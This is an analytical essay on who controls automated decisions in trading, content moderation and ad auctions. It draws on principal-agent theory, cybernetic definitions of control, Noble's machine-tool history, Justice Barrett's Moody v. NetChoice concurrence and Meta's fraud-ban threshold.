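# Whether Automation Moves Control to Small Engineering Teams or to Machines

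## How trading, moderation and advertising decisions are automated

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions that people at a firm used to make one at a time. It is widespread in financial trading, social media moderation and online advertising sales, where software now decides a great many cases before any person sees them. People disagree about who controls those decisions.

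On one view, authority has passed to the small group of people who build and own the software. On a desk of a hundred traders, each trader made some of the decisions. A program that replaces the desk carries out choices that a few quants (the mathematically trained staff who build trading models), engineers and executives made beforehand. They decide thousands of cases at once when they set up the program, and they need the cooperation of far fewer people than a manager of traders did.

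On the other view, automation took control from traders and moderators without giving it to anyone else, including the engineers. Many current systems learn their behaviour from data. Their engineers choose the data and the goal, but nobody steers the fitting process in detail. The engineers cannot predict what the system will do in a new situation, and they may be unable to explain its behaviour afterwards.

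### Written rules and learned systems

Suppose a platform wants to keep investment scams out of its feed. An engineer can write a rule that hides any post containing the words "guaranteed returns". The rule misses a scammer who types "guaranteed pr0fits", and it hides a consumer charity's post warning about guaranteed returns. When the charity complains, the engineer finds the cause in a minute and writes an exception.

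The alternative is to collect, say, 100,000 old posts, have people label each one as a scam or not, and fit a model to them. To fit the model, a program adjusts its internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The result is called a learned system because its behaviour comes from patterns in data instead of rules that someone wrote. It will probably catch "pr0fits", because posts containing it resemble the old scams in other ways. It may also hide the charity's warning, but this time there is no faulty line of code to correct. The engineer can add more charity posts to the data and fit the model again, but must then check whether the new version has become worse at something else.

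Quants, engineers, data scientists and their managers, the designers of such systems, use both methods, usually within one product.

### Trading

Traders used to judge a price, decide to buy or sell, and shout or phone the order through. Programs that followed pre-coded strategies took over part of that work. The sociologist Christian Borch describes the next step in *Trading Beyond Understanding*, in which firms build models that generate the strategies.

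Trading software starts with a price forecast. A model takes in recent prices and orders, and sometimes news, weather or satellite images, and predicts, for example, that a share now at 100.00 will probably be at 100.03 in a minute. The trade is worth making if buying and then selling the share costs 0.02, but not if it costs 0.04. The London firm XTX Markets uses machine learning to produce forecasts for over 53,000 instruments and, by its own account, trades $250 billion a day with 300 employees, or more than $800 million a day per employee.

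Software then turns the forecast into an order, choosing the venue, size, price and timing. When a pension fund wants a million shares, its broker's software splits the order into small pieces to avoid driving up the price. Older programs released the pieces on a schedule, for instance in proportion to the share's usual trading volume through the day. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), from the Dutch markets regulator AFM, describes self-learning programs that can instead change their pace as market conditions change. Some use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the outcome and shifts towards the actions that scored well.

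Before an order is sent, a risk limit blocks it if its price is far from the market price or its size exceeds a cap. This limit is usually a rule written by people, even where a learned system makes the forecast. In February, the EU's markets regulator issued a briefing on how national supervisors should examine such controls, because their practices had diverged (ESMA, 2026). The controls are meant to stop erroneous orders and malfunctions that could disrupt a market, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026).

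People still design the models, set the limits and watch the results. At XTX Markets, quantitative researchers design the models, according to the firm's *Working at XTX*. In 2016, Markets Media quoted Zar Amrolia, then the firm's co-chief executive, as saying, "We don't have any human decision making in trading." Analysts checked whether the algorithms were doing what the firm had designed them to do. *Financial Body Warns AI In Trading Needs Human Oversight* (Davidson, 2026) reports that a standards body for wholesale markets expects AI to replace humans in trading activity and calls human accountability critical for that reason.

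### Moderation

Moderators used to review posts that users had reported and remove those that broke the site's rules. On large platforms, a classifier, which is a system trained to sort items into categories, now scores each post first. A score of 0.97, for example, might mean "very probably hate speech".

A moderation classifier gives each post a score, and the system acts on posts that score above a threshold somebody has picked. Suppose that 10,000 posts in a day score above 0.80 and that 9,000 of them break the rules. With the threshold at 0.80, the platform wrongly removes 1,000 posts. Suppose also that 6,000 posts score above 0.95 and that 5,900 of them break the rules. Raising the threshold to 0.95, with the same classifier, cuts wrongful removals to 100 but leaves 3,100 more violating posts online. Platforms often use two thresholds, removing posts above the upper one automatically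 and sending those between the two to human reviewers.

A user whose post is removed can appeal, and a reviewer who restores the post issues an override, a human instruction that replaces what the system would have done. The EU's Digital Services Act gives users a legal right to appeal through a platform's complaints procedure and forbids platforms to decide complaints by automated means alone. Its strictest rules apply to services that at least a tenth of the EU's population uses each month. The Commission added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit to that group in August 2026, as Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act*. *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* reports that Meta has promised to make reporting and appealing easier on Facebook and Instagram.

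Users who lose a dispute with a platform can go to an outside body such as the Appeals Centre Europe. *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* (Glismann, 2026) reports that the Centre's staff found platforms' decisions wrong in more than 1,700 cases, for deleting either too much or too little. The count shows that people outside the companies overrule them fairly often, but it isn't an error rate for classifiers, because only users who object reach the Centre and human moderators make mistakes too. Inside the companies, people still write the rules, label examples, review posts in the middle band of classifier scores and hear appeals.

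### Advertising

An ad buyer used to choose a newspaper, page and date, and negotiate the price. Online, software chooses ads each time a person opens an app. *Experimenting with AI-driven Systems*, by Meta engineers Lees and Martin Montull (2025), describes the company's three-stage process. Retrieval narrows the available ads to a set of candidates, ranking predicts how the person would respond to each, and an auction selects the ad to show.

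The prediction matters in the auction because advertisers usually pay for results. In the simplest version, the software multiplies each bid by the predicted chance of a response. A shoe shop's bid of $10 per purchase, with a 1% predicted chance of one, is worth 10 cents to the platform for this showing. A bookshop's bid of $4 with a 4% chance is worth 16 cents, so it wins. Platforms commonly add a term for the quality of the ad. The app then shows the winning ad, records whether the person clicks or buys, and adds the record to the data for the next round of fitting.

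All of this has to finish while the app loads. Meta says its Adaptive Ranking Model, launched on Instagram in late 2025, must run within about a tenth of a second. The model has up to roughly a trillion parameters (numbers learned in training). Meta credits it with 3% more conversions (purchases or other actions an advertiser wants) and 5% more clicks among the users it targeted.

Advertisers still set the budget, the goal and usually the material. The platform's engineers build and test the models.

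### The choices that people keep

In all three pipelines, a learned system returns a number (a price, a score, the probability of a click), and code written by people turns it into an action. Reinforcement learning is a partial exception because the program learns which action to take, but people still write the scoring rules and the limits. People still make five choices in all three sectors.

| Choice | Trading | Moderation | Advertising |
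|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Profit after costs, or the cheapest execution of a client's order | Agreement with human labels | Clicks, purchases or another response |
| Training data | Which years, markets and news feeds | Which posts, and who labels them | Which past responses, from which users |
| Thresholds and weights | Smallest forecast gain worth a trade; largest order | Score at which a post comes down | How much ad quality counts against the bid |
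| Approval of changes | Sign-off on a retrained model | Trial of a new classifier before full use | Experiment, then gradual release |
| Stop | Cancel open orders and halt the program | Switch the classifier off | Return to the earlier model |

The objective is the quantity a system is set to maximise. A model cannot be fitted without one, but the objective is seldom what the firm ultimately cares about. For example, a platform that wants satisfied users may maximise clicks because it can measure them. AFM argues that human choices about objectives, constraints and data shape market integrity, and that firms remain accountable for what their self-learning models do.

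In a social media feed, a ranking weight is a number, set by people, that determines how much one predicted action counts in a post's score. If a like counts 1 and a reply counts 10, a post with a 5% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. A post with a 12% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply scores 0.12 + 0.01 = 0.13 and appears lower. If the reply weight is cut to 5, the scores become 0.10 and 0.125, and the order flips. X's feed has ranked posts this way. A person can change a weight in seconds without refitting the prediction model.

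Approving a change is slower, and in advertising it relies largely on online experiments. An online experiment, or A/B test, shows a change to a random share of users and compares them with the rest. Lees and Martin Montull give the example of an even split in which 5% of one group and 10% of the other buy something, so the second group's version is better. Because users are assigned at random, engineers can attribute the difference to the change without a theory of why it worked.

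Meta runs thousands of these experiments at once, and thousands of engineers rely on them. Each one starts as a draft, which automatic tests can block, then goes to a small trial and spreads region by region while engineers monitor its health. A "Big Red Button" is available if something goes wrong. With so many people making changes, each change needs an owner, a point Lees and Martin Montull illustrate with a mock proverb about a dog that belongs to everyone and that nobody feeds.

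Trading firms face similar demands from regulators. AFM wants them to keep records of model versions, retraining, changes to the objective and human interventions. The EU's technical standard for algorithmic trading, RTS 6, requires firms to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately.

### How much is automated

Finance has the best figures on automated decisions. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator, survey the firms they supervise. In the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 118 firms reported that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making. Of those, 24% were semi-autonomous, with people overseeing the critical or ambiguous decisions. Only 2% of all uses were fully autonomous.

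The regulators published the next edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. Its detailed questions concerned AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of several steps. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the results for the 105 firms that completed the full survey:

| Firms that have deployed | Share |
|---|---|
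| AI agents of any kind | 80% |
| Agents that act within predefined rules | 46% |
| Agents that need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Agents with broad autonomy | 2% |

No more than 9% of firms expected to let agents execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, even counting plans for the coming year. The 2% in this survey cannot be compared with the 2% in the 2024 survey to show a trend, because the 2024 survey counted uses of AI and this one counted firms. This survey's 2% is also only two of 105 firms.

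By comparison, The TRADE's *Beyond the Data* cites 2022 estimates that algorithmic trading makes up about 60 to 73% of US share trading, 40 to 50% of European share trading and over 70% of futures trading. Business Standard's *Trading with machine* reports that algorithms dominate every segment of India's National Stock Exchange. The figures differ because the sources count different things. For example, a program that splits a pension fund's order into smaller trades on a fixed schedule counts as algorithmic trading, but it would not usually be called an autonomous agent.

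JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times report that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). The report probably refers to AI agents rather than all learned models, because AFM found that machine learning is already widespread in algorithmic trading but calls fully autonomous trading by agents "not widespread".

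Ad auctions are almost entirely automated, since no person can pick an ad in a tenth of a second, but advertisers differ in how much of the targeting and budgeting they also automate. The Digital Services Act requires platforms that remove a post to state whether they used automated means.

Many firms also buy their systems, which changes who makes the five choices. Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that UK financial firms reported in 2026. They provided 53% of the systems that the firms rated highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. A bank that buys a model can set its own limits and stop using it, but the vendor usually chooses the objective and the training data and decides when to change the model. Only 24% of the firms said they knew their outside systems well.

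## What it means to control an automated system

A bank that buys a trading model it barely understands can still limit the model's trades and switch it off. Two people could agree on every fact about this case and still disagree about whether the bank controls the model, because people use "control" to mean giving a machine orders, understanding it, owning it or being responsible for what it does.

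### Setting goals and achieving them

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This definition starts from what people want rather than from the thing they want to command. A goal is a state of the world that somebody wants, such as an office that stays within two degrees of 20°C. It must not be something that is certain to happen anyway, so nobody controls the sunrise. Achieving a goal by luck does not count as control either, so a lottery winner did not control the draw.

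Suppose an advertising platform wants scams to make up fewer than one in a thousand of the ads it shows. If the platform keeps the rate below that level month after month while scammers change their methods, it controls its scam rate, even if nobody there knows why the system blocked a particular ad.

Some theorists doubt that anyone controls complex systems. Watson and Brezovec hold that outsiders can only "perturb" a political system or a public debate, and they recommend watching how such a system works and shaping its conditions. Chin and colleagues reply that a person who does this and reliably gets the result she wanted is in control. Designers of learned systems work in much this way, so by this standard they control a system if they reliably get the results they want from it. Only evidence about the particular system can show whether they do.

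### The four requirements

Chin and colleagues list four things that control requires. The platform with the scam problem needs all of them.

Controlling an automated system requires someone who can set its goals and change them when circumstances change. A tourist stuck in traffic can save the holiday by booking a later flight, but one who insists on the original flight may lose both. Similarly, if scammers move from ads to private messages, a platform trying to stop them must be able to make messages its new target. It can't do this if its departments cannot agree on what a scam is, however good its software.

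Control also requires a working control loop, which means sensing what is happening, deciding what to do, intervening, and checking the result. Each part can fail separately. If the platform measures scams by user complaints, it misses every victim who has not yet noticed the fraud and underestimates the scam rate. Staff may know the true rate but be unable to agree on a response, or they may agree on a fix but release it a week after the scammers have moved on.

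The loop also needs enough capacity. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called this requisite variety, meaning that a system must have enough different responses to deal with the conditions it meets. A heater that copes with an ordinary winter may fail in a blizzard, and a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year is too slow in any weather. Fifty reviewers who each check 200 ads a day can handle 10,000 ads. If scammers submit 200,000 reworded copies in a day, most will go unchecked that day, even if the reviewers' judgement is perfect.

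Finally, the parts of the system must pursue compatible goals. Chin and colleagues imagine a delivery company that pays drivers a bonus for every parcel they scan at the right address. A dishonest driver can scan a parcel, collect the bonus and keep the parcel. In the platform's case, the team that ranks ads may have set its learned system to maximise clicks, and a promise of easy money gets a lot of clicks. The ranking system then works against the anti-scam team, although both teams are doing their jobs well.

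The last two requirements are in tension, because rules that keep a subsystem aligned usually limit what it can do. A learned classifier catches misspelled scams that a written rule misses, but the platform must accept a boundary between scams and honest ads that no person set. When a firm replaces rules with a learned system, it mainly gains variety and gives up some alignment.

### Whose control, and at what level

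A shepherd with a dog controls the flock without controlling where each sheep steps. Chin and colleagues conclude from such cases that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. A quant may not control a model's individual trades but still keep the firm's total exposure within the limit she set. When a classifier replaces moderators, the moderators lose control of individual removals, and the platform's managers may gain control of the overall removal rate, which was hard to steer when a few thousand people with differing judgements made the decisions.

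Losses at a low level sometimes spread to higher levels. The *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg opened five. The captain lost his ship and his life, while some passengers still reached America, a few days late and without their luggage.

The idea of levels is easy to abuse. When a company's feed produces an embarrassing result, an executive can always move up a level and say that the company still controls its business. The definition partly guards against this, because control requires a goal that somebody set and that could have gone unmet. Staying in business is a weak goal for a firm that was never in danger of closing.

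### Prediction, understanding, ownership and responsibility

Controlling a system requires predicting how it will respond to one's actions, but not everything it will do. Chin and colleagues cite a theorem by Conant and Ashby that a good regulator must contain a model of what it regulates. A householder with a good thermostat has to know that turning the dial up makes the house warmer, but she can keep the house warm without predicting when the boiler will fire. Prediction alone does not give control, since a forecaster may predict a storm to the hour and be unable to do anything about it.

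Understanding a system is also different from controlling it. Few truck drivers could design a gearbox, yet they steer well enough. A mechanic watching a truck roll downhill may understand exactly why the brakes failed but be unable to stop it. Opacity, meaning that even the designers cannot say why a system gave a particular output, is therefore a reason to suspect that they lack control, but not proof.

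Someone can own a thing, or be responsible for it, without controlling it. Shareholders own a company, but they can vote only on certain matters, such as a merger or the election of directors, and the managers run it. An employer may have to pay for a crash that a delivery driver caused, even though nobody in the office could have steered the vehicle.

*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) bases "meaningful human control", an idea that grew out of debates over autonomous weapons, on human understanding, the ability to intervene, and responsibility that an investigator can trace to a person. By that standard, a firm that reliably hits its targets with an opaque system does not have meaningful control. The standard makes sense for weapons, where somebody must answer for a death. It is less useful for finding out who steers a trading model, because it rules out control without understanding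 by definition, and whether control requires understanding is a large part of the dispute.

Liu and Xu also sort decisions by risk. They would give AI full authority over low-risk routine work, require human supervision of moderate-risk work, and let people make the final decision where the risk is high. They classify content moderation as moderate-risk. A platform that automatically removes posts above an upper threshold could meet the supervision requirement if supervision means checking the error rate, but not if it means reviewing each post.

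### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. A subordinate can hold real authority by knowing much more than the boss, who can always reverse the subordinate's decisions but will usually have no good reason to.

In their model, a principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate) choose one project from several that look alike at first. The principal's favourite would earn her a profit of B. The agent's favourite would give him a private benefit of b, perhaps an easier job or a better CV. Each can put effort into learning what the projects are worth. The principal learns everything with probability E and otherwise learns nothing. The same is true of the agent, with probability e.

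If the principal learns the payoffs, she picks her favourite. If she does not but the agent does, he proposes his favourite and she approves it, because on average it is worth something to her and picking blindly could be disastrous. If neither learns anything, they do nothing. Aghion and Tirole write the principal's expected payoff as

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

where g(E) is what her effort costs her. The Greek letter alpha, α, is the congruence parameter, the fraction of B that she can expect to get when the agent's favourite goes ahead. The agent's expected payoff has the same shape,

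Eβb + (1 − E)eb − h(e)

with β as the fraction of b that he gets from her favourite and h(e) as the cost of his effort. The middle term in both formulas contains (1 − E)e, the probability that the agent in effect decides.

Suppose a head of advertising personally studies most of the campaigns her staff propose, with E = 0.7 and e = 0.6. Her firm then automates the work. She is now responsible for far more decisions, each made much faster, so E falls to 0.1. The system has far more data than her staff had, so e rises to 0.95.

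| | She decides | The agent in effect decides | Nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| E = 0.7, e = 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| E = 0.1, e = 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.855 | 0.045 |

Her formal rights are the same in both rows. She can still veto anything, and who reports to whom has not changed.

Two of Aghion and Tirole's results explain why E might fall like this. The first is overload. A principal with m subordinates finds each additional unit of attention harder to give, so she attends to each subordinate only until (1 − αe)B, the gain from knowing a little more, equals g′(mE), the marginal cost of her total effort. E therefore shrinks as m grows. The second is urgency. When a product will soon be obsolete, each day of checking uses up part of its life, so she checks briefly or not at all. Ad auctions leave no time to check individual decisions.

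The model applies to automation in two ways, which correspond to the two sides of the dispute over who has control. The executives can be the principal and the engineers the agent, in which case real authority moves to a few people with technical knowledge. The engineers can also be the principal and the learned system the agent, in which case real authority moves to the software. The model fits this second case less well, because software has no career to advance and, unlike the model's human agent, does not work harder when its boss stops interfering. The information gap remains, though, and so does the conflict of aims, which here comes from an imperfect objective, such as using clicks to measure user satisfaction.

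Aghion and Tirole also describe a case in which an uninformed principal still has power. If some possible project would lose her money, she can refuse to approve any proposal until the agent shows her that it isn't that project. A trading firm's cap on order size works similarly, because the risk manager needs to know only that an order is too small to ruin the firm, not whether it is a good trade.

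### When the loss is small

Whether the head of advertising should mind losing real authority depends on α. Suppose B is 100 and the cost of effort is left out. If α is 0.9, her expected profit is 70 + 16.2 = 86.2 before automation and 10 + 76.95 = 86.95 after it. She makes one decision in ten instead of seven in ten, but her expected profit rises slightly, even before counting the effort she saves. If α is 0.3, her expected profit drops from 75.4 to 35.65. She breaks even at an α of about 0.89.

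She has lost authority over the decisions whether α is high or low, but she keeps control, in Chin and colleagues' sense, of the profit she was after if α is high and loses it if α is low.

The formal right itself becomes less valuable to her as she knows less. Giving it to the agent matters only when both of them know the payoffs and disagree, so with their efforts held fixed, it lowers her expected payoff by Ee(1 − α)B. At α = 0.3, this loss is 29.4 before automation and 6.65 after it.

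The model treats α as a known constant, but a real firm has to estimate it with the same scarce attention that made E small. Random sampling helps. If staff check 200 randomly chosen decisions and find that 180 were what the firm would have wanted, agreement is around 90%, give or take four percentage points, but here that range still includes the break-even point. A sample of 200 will also probably miss a mistake that happens once in 10,000 orders, although it might cost more than all the good orders earned. And α can change after the audit, because the system gets new data or because the people it deals with learn to exploit it.

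### Dividing authority between people and AI

So far a lower E has come from overload and haste, but it may also come from people no longer trying. In 2020 the economist Susan Athey and her colleagues Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans modeled a firm that must divide authority between an AI system and a worker. A worker who expects the AI to decide has less reason to study the case, a danger that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) likens to falling asleep at the wheel. As *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) sums up the result, a firm that wants effort from its worker may refuse to delegate to the AI even when the AI performs better.

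This is a reason for platforms to give human reviewers cases in which their answer counts. If a reviewer agrees with the classifier 400 times in a row and nothing happens when she disagrees, she will sensibly stop reading the posts, though the firm will still list her as a safeguard. She may also lose the skill of judging them. Chin and colleagues cite randomised trials in which participants worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant and then lost access to it without warning. They solved 57% of the test problems, against 73% for people who had never had the assistant. An engineer who must take over from a failed system is in roughly that position, though solving fractions is very different from handling a market in trouble.

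Evidence from workplaces is thin. Espinal Maya reviewed 120 papers on how firms organise work around AI and found that only 14 directly addressed who has the authority to decide. Espinal Maya's adaptation of Aghion and Tirole's terms is easy to misread because it links the AI's superior information with formal authority and the worker's grasp of context with real authority. In the original model, superior information gives real authority, and formal authority comes from a contract, a charter or the law. A learned system that knows more than its supervisor can therefore gain considerable real authority without anyone granting it any.

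### Could not steer, or chose not to

When an automated system does harm, its owners may say that they could not have prevented it, and their critics may say that they did not want to. The dispute about control depends on this difference, which Chin and colleagues' framework blurs. They distinguish what a system can do from what it will do, but they treat both kinds of failure as failures of variety. For example, a heater may leave a room cold in a blizzard because it is too weak, or because somebody has capped its power to save fuel.

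A simple test separates the heaters. Once people knew about the outcome, was there a working remedy, and did they use it?

| After the outcome became known | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| They used a remedy and it worked | They had control, after a delay |
| A remedy would have worked and they did not use it | They chose not to steer |
| They tried the remedies they had and none worked | They could not steer |
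| Nobody found out | Their sensing failed; ask whether they could have looked |

The test must be applied to a named person. Suppose an engineer finds that a ranking weight promotes abusive posts and proposes a lower one, but an executive decides to keep it because people spend more time in the app. The executive could have changed the weight and chose not to, while the engineer had no power to change it. Saying that "the company" kept the weight hides this difference. Users could not control the outcome, whichever of the two made the decision.

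Control also has to be judged against a stated goal. A platform can always stop its feed from showing abuse by switching the feed off, but if that is the only way, the platform has lost control with respect to its actual goal of running a feed without abuse. Timing matters as well. If a trading program loses $50 million in ten minutes before somebody halts it, the firm regains control of the program but does not get the money back.

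Cost is the hardest part of defining control. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which the agent acts without permission and the principal can reverse the decision later at a cost. If a reversal costs $30,000, a sensible manager will undo a $100,000 mistake but let a $10,000 one stand. Leaving the small mistake alone is still her choice, and it may be a good one. They also point out that bosses sometimes hold back in minor matters so that subordinates keep showing initiative. This differs from rubber-stamping because such a boss knows enough to overrule and decides against it. A firm that rejects a fix because it would cost a twentieth of its revenue has also made a choice. If the fix would have cost nearly all of its revenue, the firm still chose, but we learn little about its character from that choice.

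Dated records are better evidence of who controls an automated system than a count of overrides, which will not settle the question. The records can show when somebody raised a problem, what remedy they proposed, who rejected it and the reason given. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting overrides as one measure of real authority, but warn that the count needs correcting because an agent who expects a veto does not make the proposal. A team that never overrides its model may have stopped checking it, or may have retrained it until it no longer produces the outputs they used to reject.

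### Barrett's question about "hateful" posts

The Supreme Court of the United States faced a hard version of this problem in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a challenge to Texas and Florida laws that regulate large internet platforms. In July 2024 it unanimously sent both cases back to the lower courts because neither had properly analysed the challenge, according to SCOTUSblog's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC*. The majority also said that a platform's selection of posts for its main feed can be speech that the First Amendment protects.

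In a concurring opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett discussed two hypothetical uses of algorithms to moderate content (U.S. Supreme Court, 2024). In the first, people at a platform decide to remove posts that promote a certain candidate and build an algorithm to find and delete them. She wrote that the First Amendment protects that decision even if the algorithm does most of the deleting with no person involved, because it only carries out a human choice. In the second, the platform's owners ask an AI tool simply to remove "hateful" content. She asked whether any human being has chosen not to express a particular view if a large language model works out what is hateful. Her wording about choosing not to express a view comes from an earlier case that, as the Congressional Research Service explains, let the organisers of a parade exclude marchers whose message they did not want to convey.

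Barrett did not answer her own question. It matters in practice because she was one of only five justices who supported the whole majority opinion, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) points out. Barthold calls her opinion "wholly wrong" in *Barrett's Moody Concurrence*, an episode of a podcast from the think tank TechFreedom, and maintains that the First Amendment protects algorithms and AI.

The owner in her example chose to have a rule, worded it, picked the tool and let it delete posts without review, but he did not obviously choose where "hateful" ends. The tool might remove 10,000 posts in a week, of which some 9,000 are threats and slurs that nearly anyone would have expected the word to cover. The other thousand include jokes about a religion and posts that quote an insult to complain about it. The owner's instruction decided the first group, but the model's training decided the rest,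 even though he had formal authority over those removals too.

An owner who gave the same one-word order to 500 human moderators would be just as vague, but for each doubtful removal, a person would have read the post and made the decision. With the language model, anyone looking for that person ends up at the engineers who trained it, possibly at another company, who have never heard of the post or the platform's rule.

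What the owner does after setting up the tool can change whether the removals count as his choice. Suppose he reads a sample of them every month, sees that jokes about religion are disappearing, and could stop this by adding a sentence to the instruction. If he leaves the instruction alone, the later removals are his choice by the test above. If he never looks, he has only a general wish and a tool to carry it out, and it is hard to find his decision in any of the thousand doubtful cases. This doesn't settle the constitutional question, which is about expression rather than control, and a court might well hold that choosing the tool was expressive enough.

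Barrett also asked whether it would matter that a platform with foreign owners employs Americans to build its moderation algorithms, if they do so at the direction of executives abroad. In that example, people clearly made the choice, but it is hard to say whether it belonged to the executives who gave the order or to the engineers who turned it into software.

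## The argument that control passes to a few designers and executives

Barrett's foreign executives and their American engineers are both small groups, whichever of them really decides. One side of the dispute about automation builds its case on that smallness. The argument runs as follows:

1. Automation removes many people from a decision.
2. The choices that people still make, such as a threshold, settle a very large number of cases at once.
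3. Few people make those choices.
4. Those few therefore hold the authority that the others lost.

The argument rests largely on the fact that executives need fewer people's cooperation when software does the work. Suppose a platform's chief executive wants to go easy on a big advertiser. If 500 moderators review the ads, most of them have to cooperate, some will forget, and one may call a journalist. If a classifier reviews them, one engineer can add an exemption that applies to all of the advertiser's ads from then on. The executive had the same formal authority before automation, but the moderators could quietly obstruct it.

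The conclusion also depends on the unlisted assumption that authority lost by one group must pass to another. That authority could instead go to nobody, if the software behaves in ways that no one chose.

### Machinists, programmers and managers

The historian David Noble made a similar argument about machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts to shape. *Social choice in machine design* (Noble, 1979) compares two ways of automating them after the Second World War. In record-playback, which General Electric and a few other firms developed in 1946 and 1947, a machinist made the first part by hand while a tape recorded the machine's movements, and playing the tape back produced copies. In numerical control, a programmer started from the engineering drawing, calculated the path of the cutting tool and coded it onto a tape as hundreds or thousands of instructions, which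 at least in theory removed the need for the machinist's judgement.

Numerical control won out over record-playback. Noble grants that it had practical advantages, such as cutting complicated aircraft parts that record-playback could not, and the US military spent at least $62 million on it between 1949 and 1959. But he also found that managers wanted control of the shop floor, where machinists had long set their own pace. One person who saw record-playback demonstrated asked instead for something that would "do what we say, not what we do". A consulting engineer who worked on both technologies told Noble that numerical control brought a "shift of control to management". By this account, managers chose the machine that let them, rather than the machinists, decide cutting speed and therefore output.

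The plan worked less well than they had hoped. Tools wear down and castings vary, so operators had to keep stepping in, and the machines had dials that let them override the programmed speed. In many shops, Noble found the dials set at 70 or 80% of that speed. Some managers responded by programming the machines at 130%. Others locked the dials, and their shops then had trouble turning out usable parts. Managers had gained formal authority over the pace of work, but operators still controlled much of it in practice.

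Who had control also varied between factories with similar machines. At General Electric's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, only supervisors and programmers could edit the programs. At a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, operators routinely rewrote them, and a programmer approved each new version before it went into the library. Noble attributes the operators' control to a strong local union, which had its own representative for new computer systems. In *Forces of Production*, a reissue of his 1984 book on the same history, Noble (2011) describes technology as a range of possibilities from which people choose.

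Critics thought Noble overstated the case. *David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary in the journal *Technology and Culture*, reports that the labour historian David Brody accused him of dogmatism and that Merritt Roe Smith, who admired the book, faulted him for neglecting economic explanations. The toolmaker B. Kuttner made the most concrete objection in a 1984 letter to *The New York Review of Books*. He argued that aircraft plants were not typical and that most numerically controlled machines were in small job shops, where an experienced machinist planned the cuts and ran the machine. James Fallows, who had reviewed the book, replied that plants with more than a hundred employees had 60% of the machines, but he agreed that Noble had been too quick to treat automation as a loss of skill.

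Later evidence partly supports each of them. Cutting Tool Engineering's *Human Touch* cites an estimate that machinists write the programs at the machine in 60% of shops with computerised tools. Kelley's study of American plants, *Alternative Forms of Work Organization Under Programmable Automation*, found that white-collar and blue-collar workers shared control. Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith's *Automation After the Assembly Line* (2022) found that industries more exposed to computerised tools gained jobs overall, while less-educated workers lost them. Union employment in those industries grew and non-union employment shrank. These figures measure jobs, not who set the cutting speed, but they fit Noble's view that the outcome depends on how strong each side is. The evidence fits his worry about small firms less well, because the spread of the tools did not change the size distribution of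 factories.

Machinists had an advantage that moderators and ad buyers lack, because the machines turned out scrap without them. Managers who locked the controls ended up with faulty parts and idle machines. Nobody can intervene in an ad auction, which is over in a tenth of a second and runs well without a person. In this respect, the machine-tool case probably understates how much authority automation can take from the people it replaces.

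### Meta's fraud threshold

The best-documented case of a few choices determining many outcomes comes from Meta's advertising business. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints a series of 2025 news stories based on internal Meta documents. In one document, Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion. In another, it estimated that users saw 15 billion ads a day with clear signs of fraud. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10% figure "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but he did not give a corrected figure.

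Before each auction, Meta's software estimates the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud. According to the documents, Meta bans the advertiser only if the estimate is at least 95%. If the estimate is lower but the advertiser is still a likely scammer, Meta charges it more to win an auction.

If a model gives five advertisers fraud scores of 0.97, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.60, a threshold of 0.95 bans one of them and a threshold of 0.80 bans four, although the model and the advertisers are the same. If there are 1,000 advertisers at each score and the scores are accurate, 900 of the 1,000 scored at 0.90 are frauds.

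| Threshold | Fraudsters banned | Honest advertisers banned | Fraudsters still advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 970 | 30 | 3,280 |
| 0.80 | 3,650 | 350 | 600 |

Lowering the threshold removes 2,680 more fraudsters but also bans 320 more honest businesses. Whether to lower it depends on how bad each mistake is. Among advertisers who score exactly 0.95, there are 19 fraudsters for every honest one, so a person who weighs the two mistakes and sets the threshold there is treating a wrongful ban as 19 times as bad as leaving a fraudster on the platform. At 0.80, the ratio is four to one. A better model would make fewer mistakes of both kinds, but it would not determine which ratio to use.

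These ratios are accurate only if the scores are. If Meta's model gives honest advertisers high scores too often, a strict threshold is more defensible than it looks. The choice is also easier to defend because Meta charges suspect advertisers a higher price.

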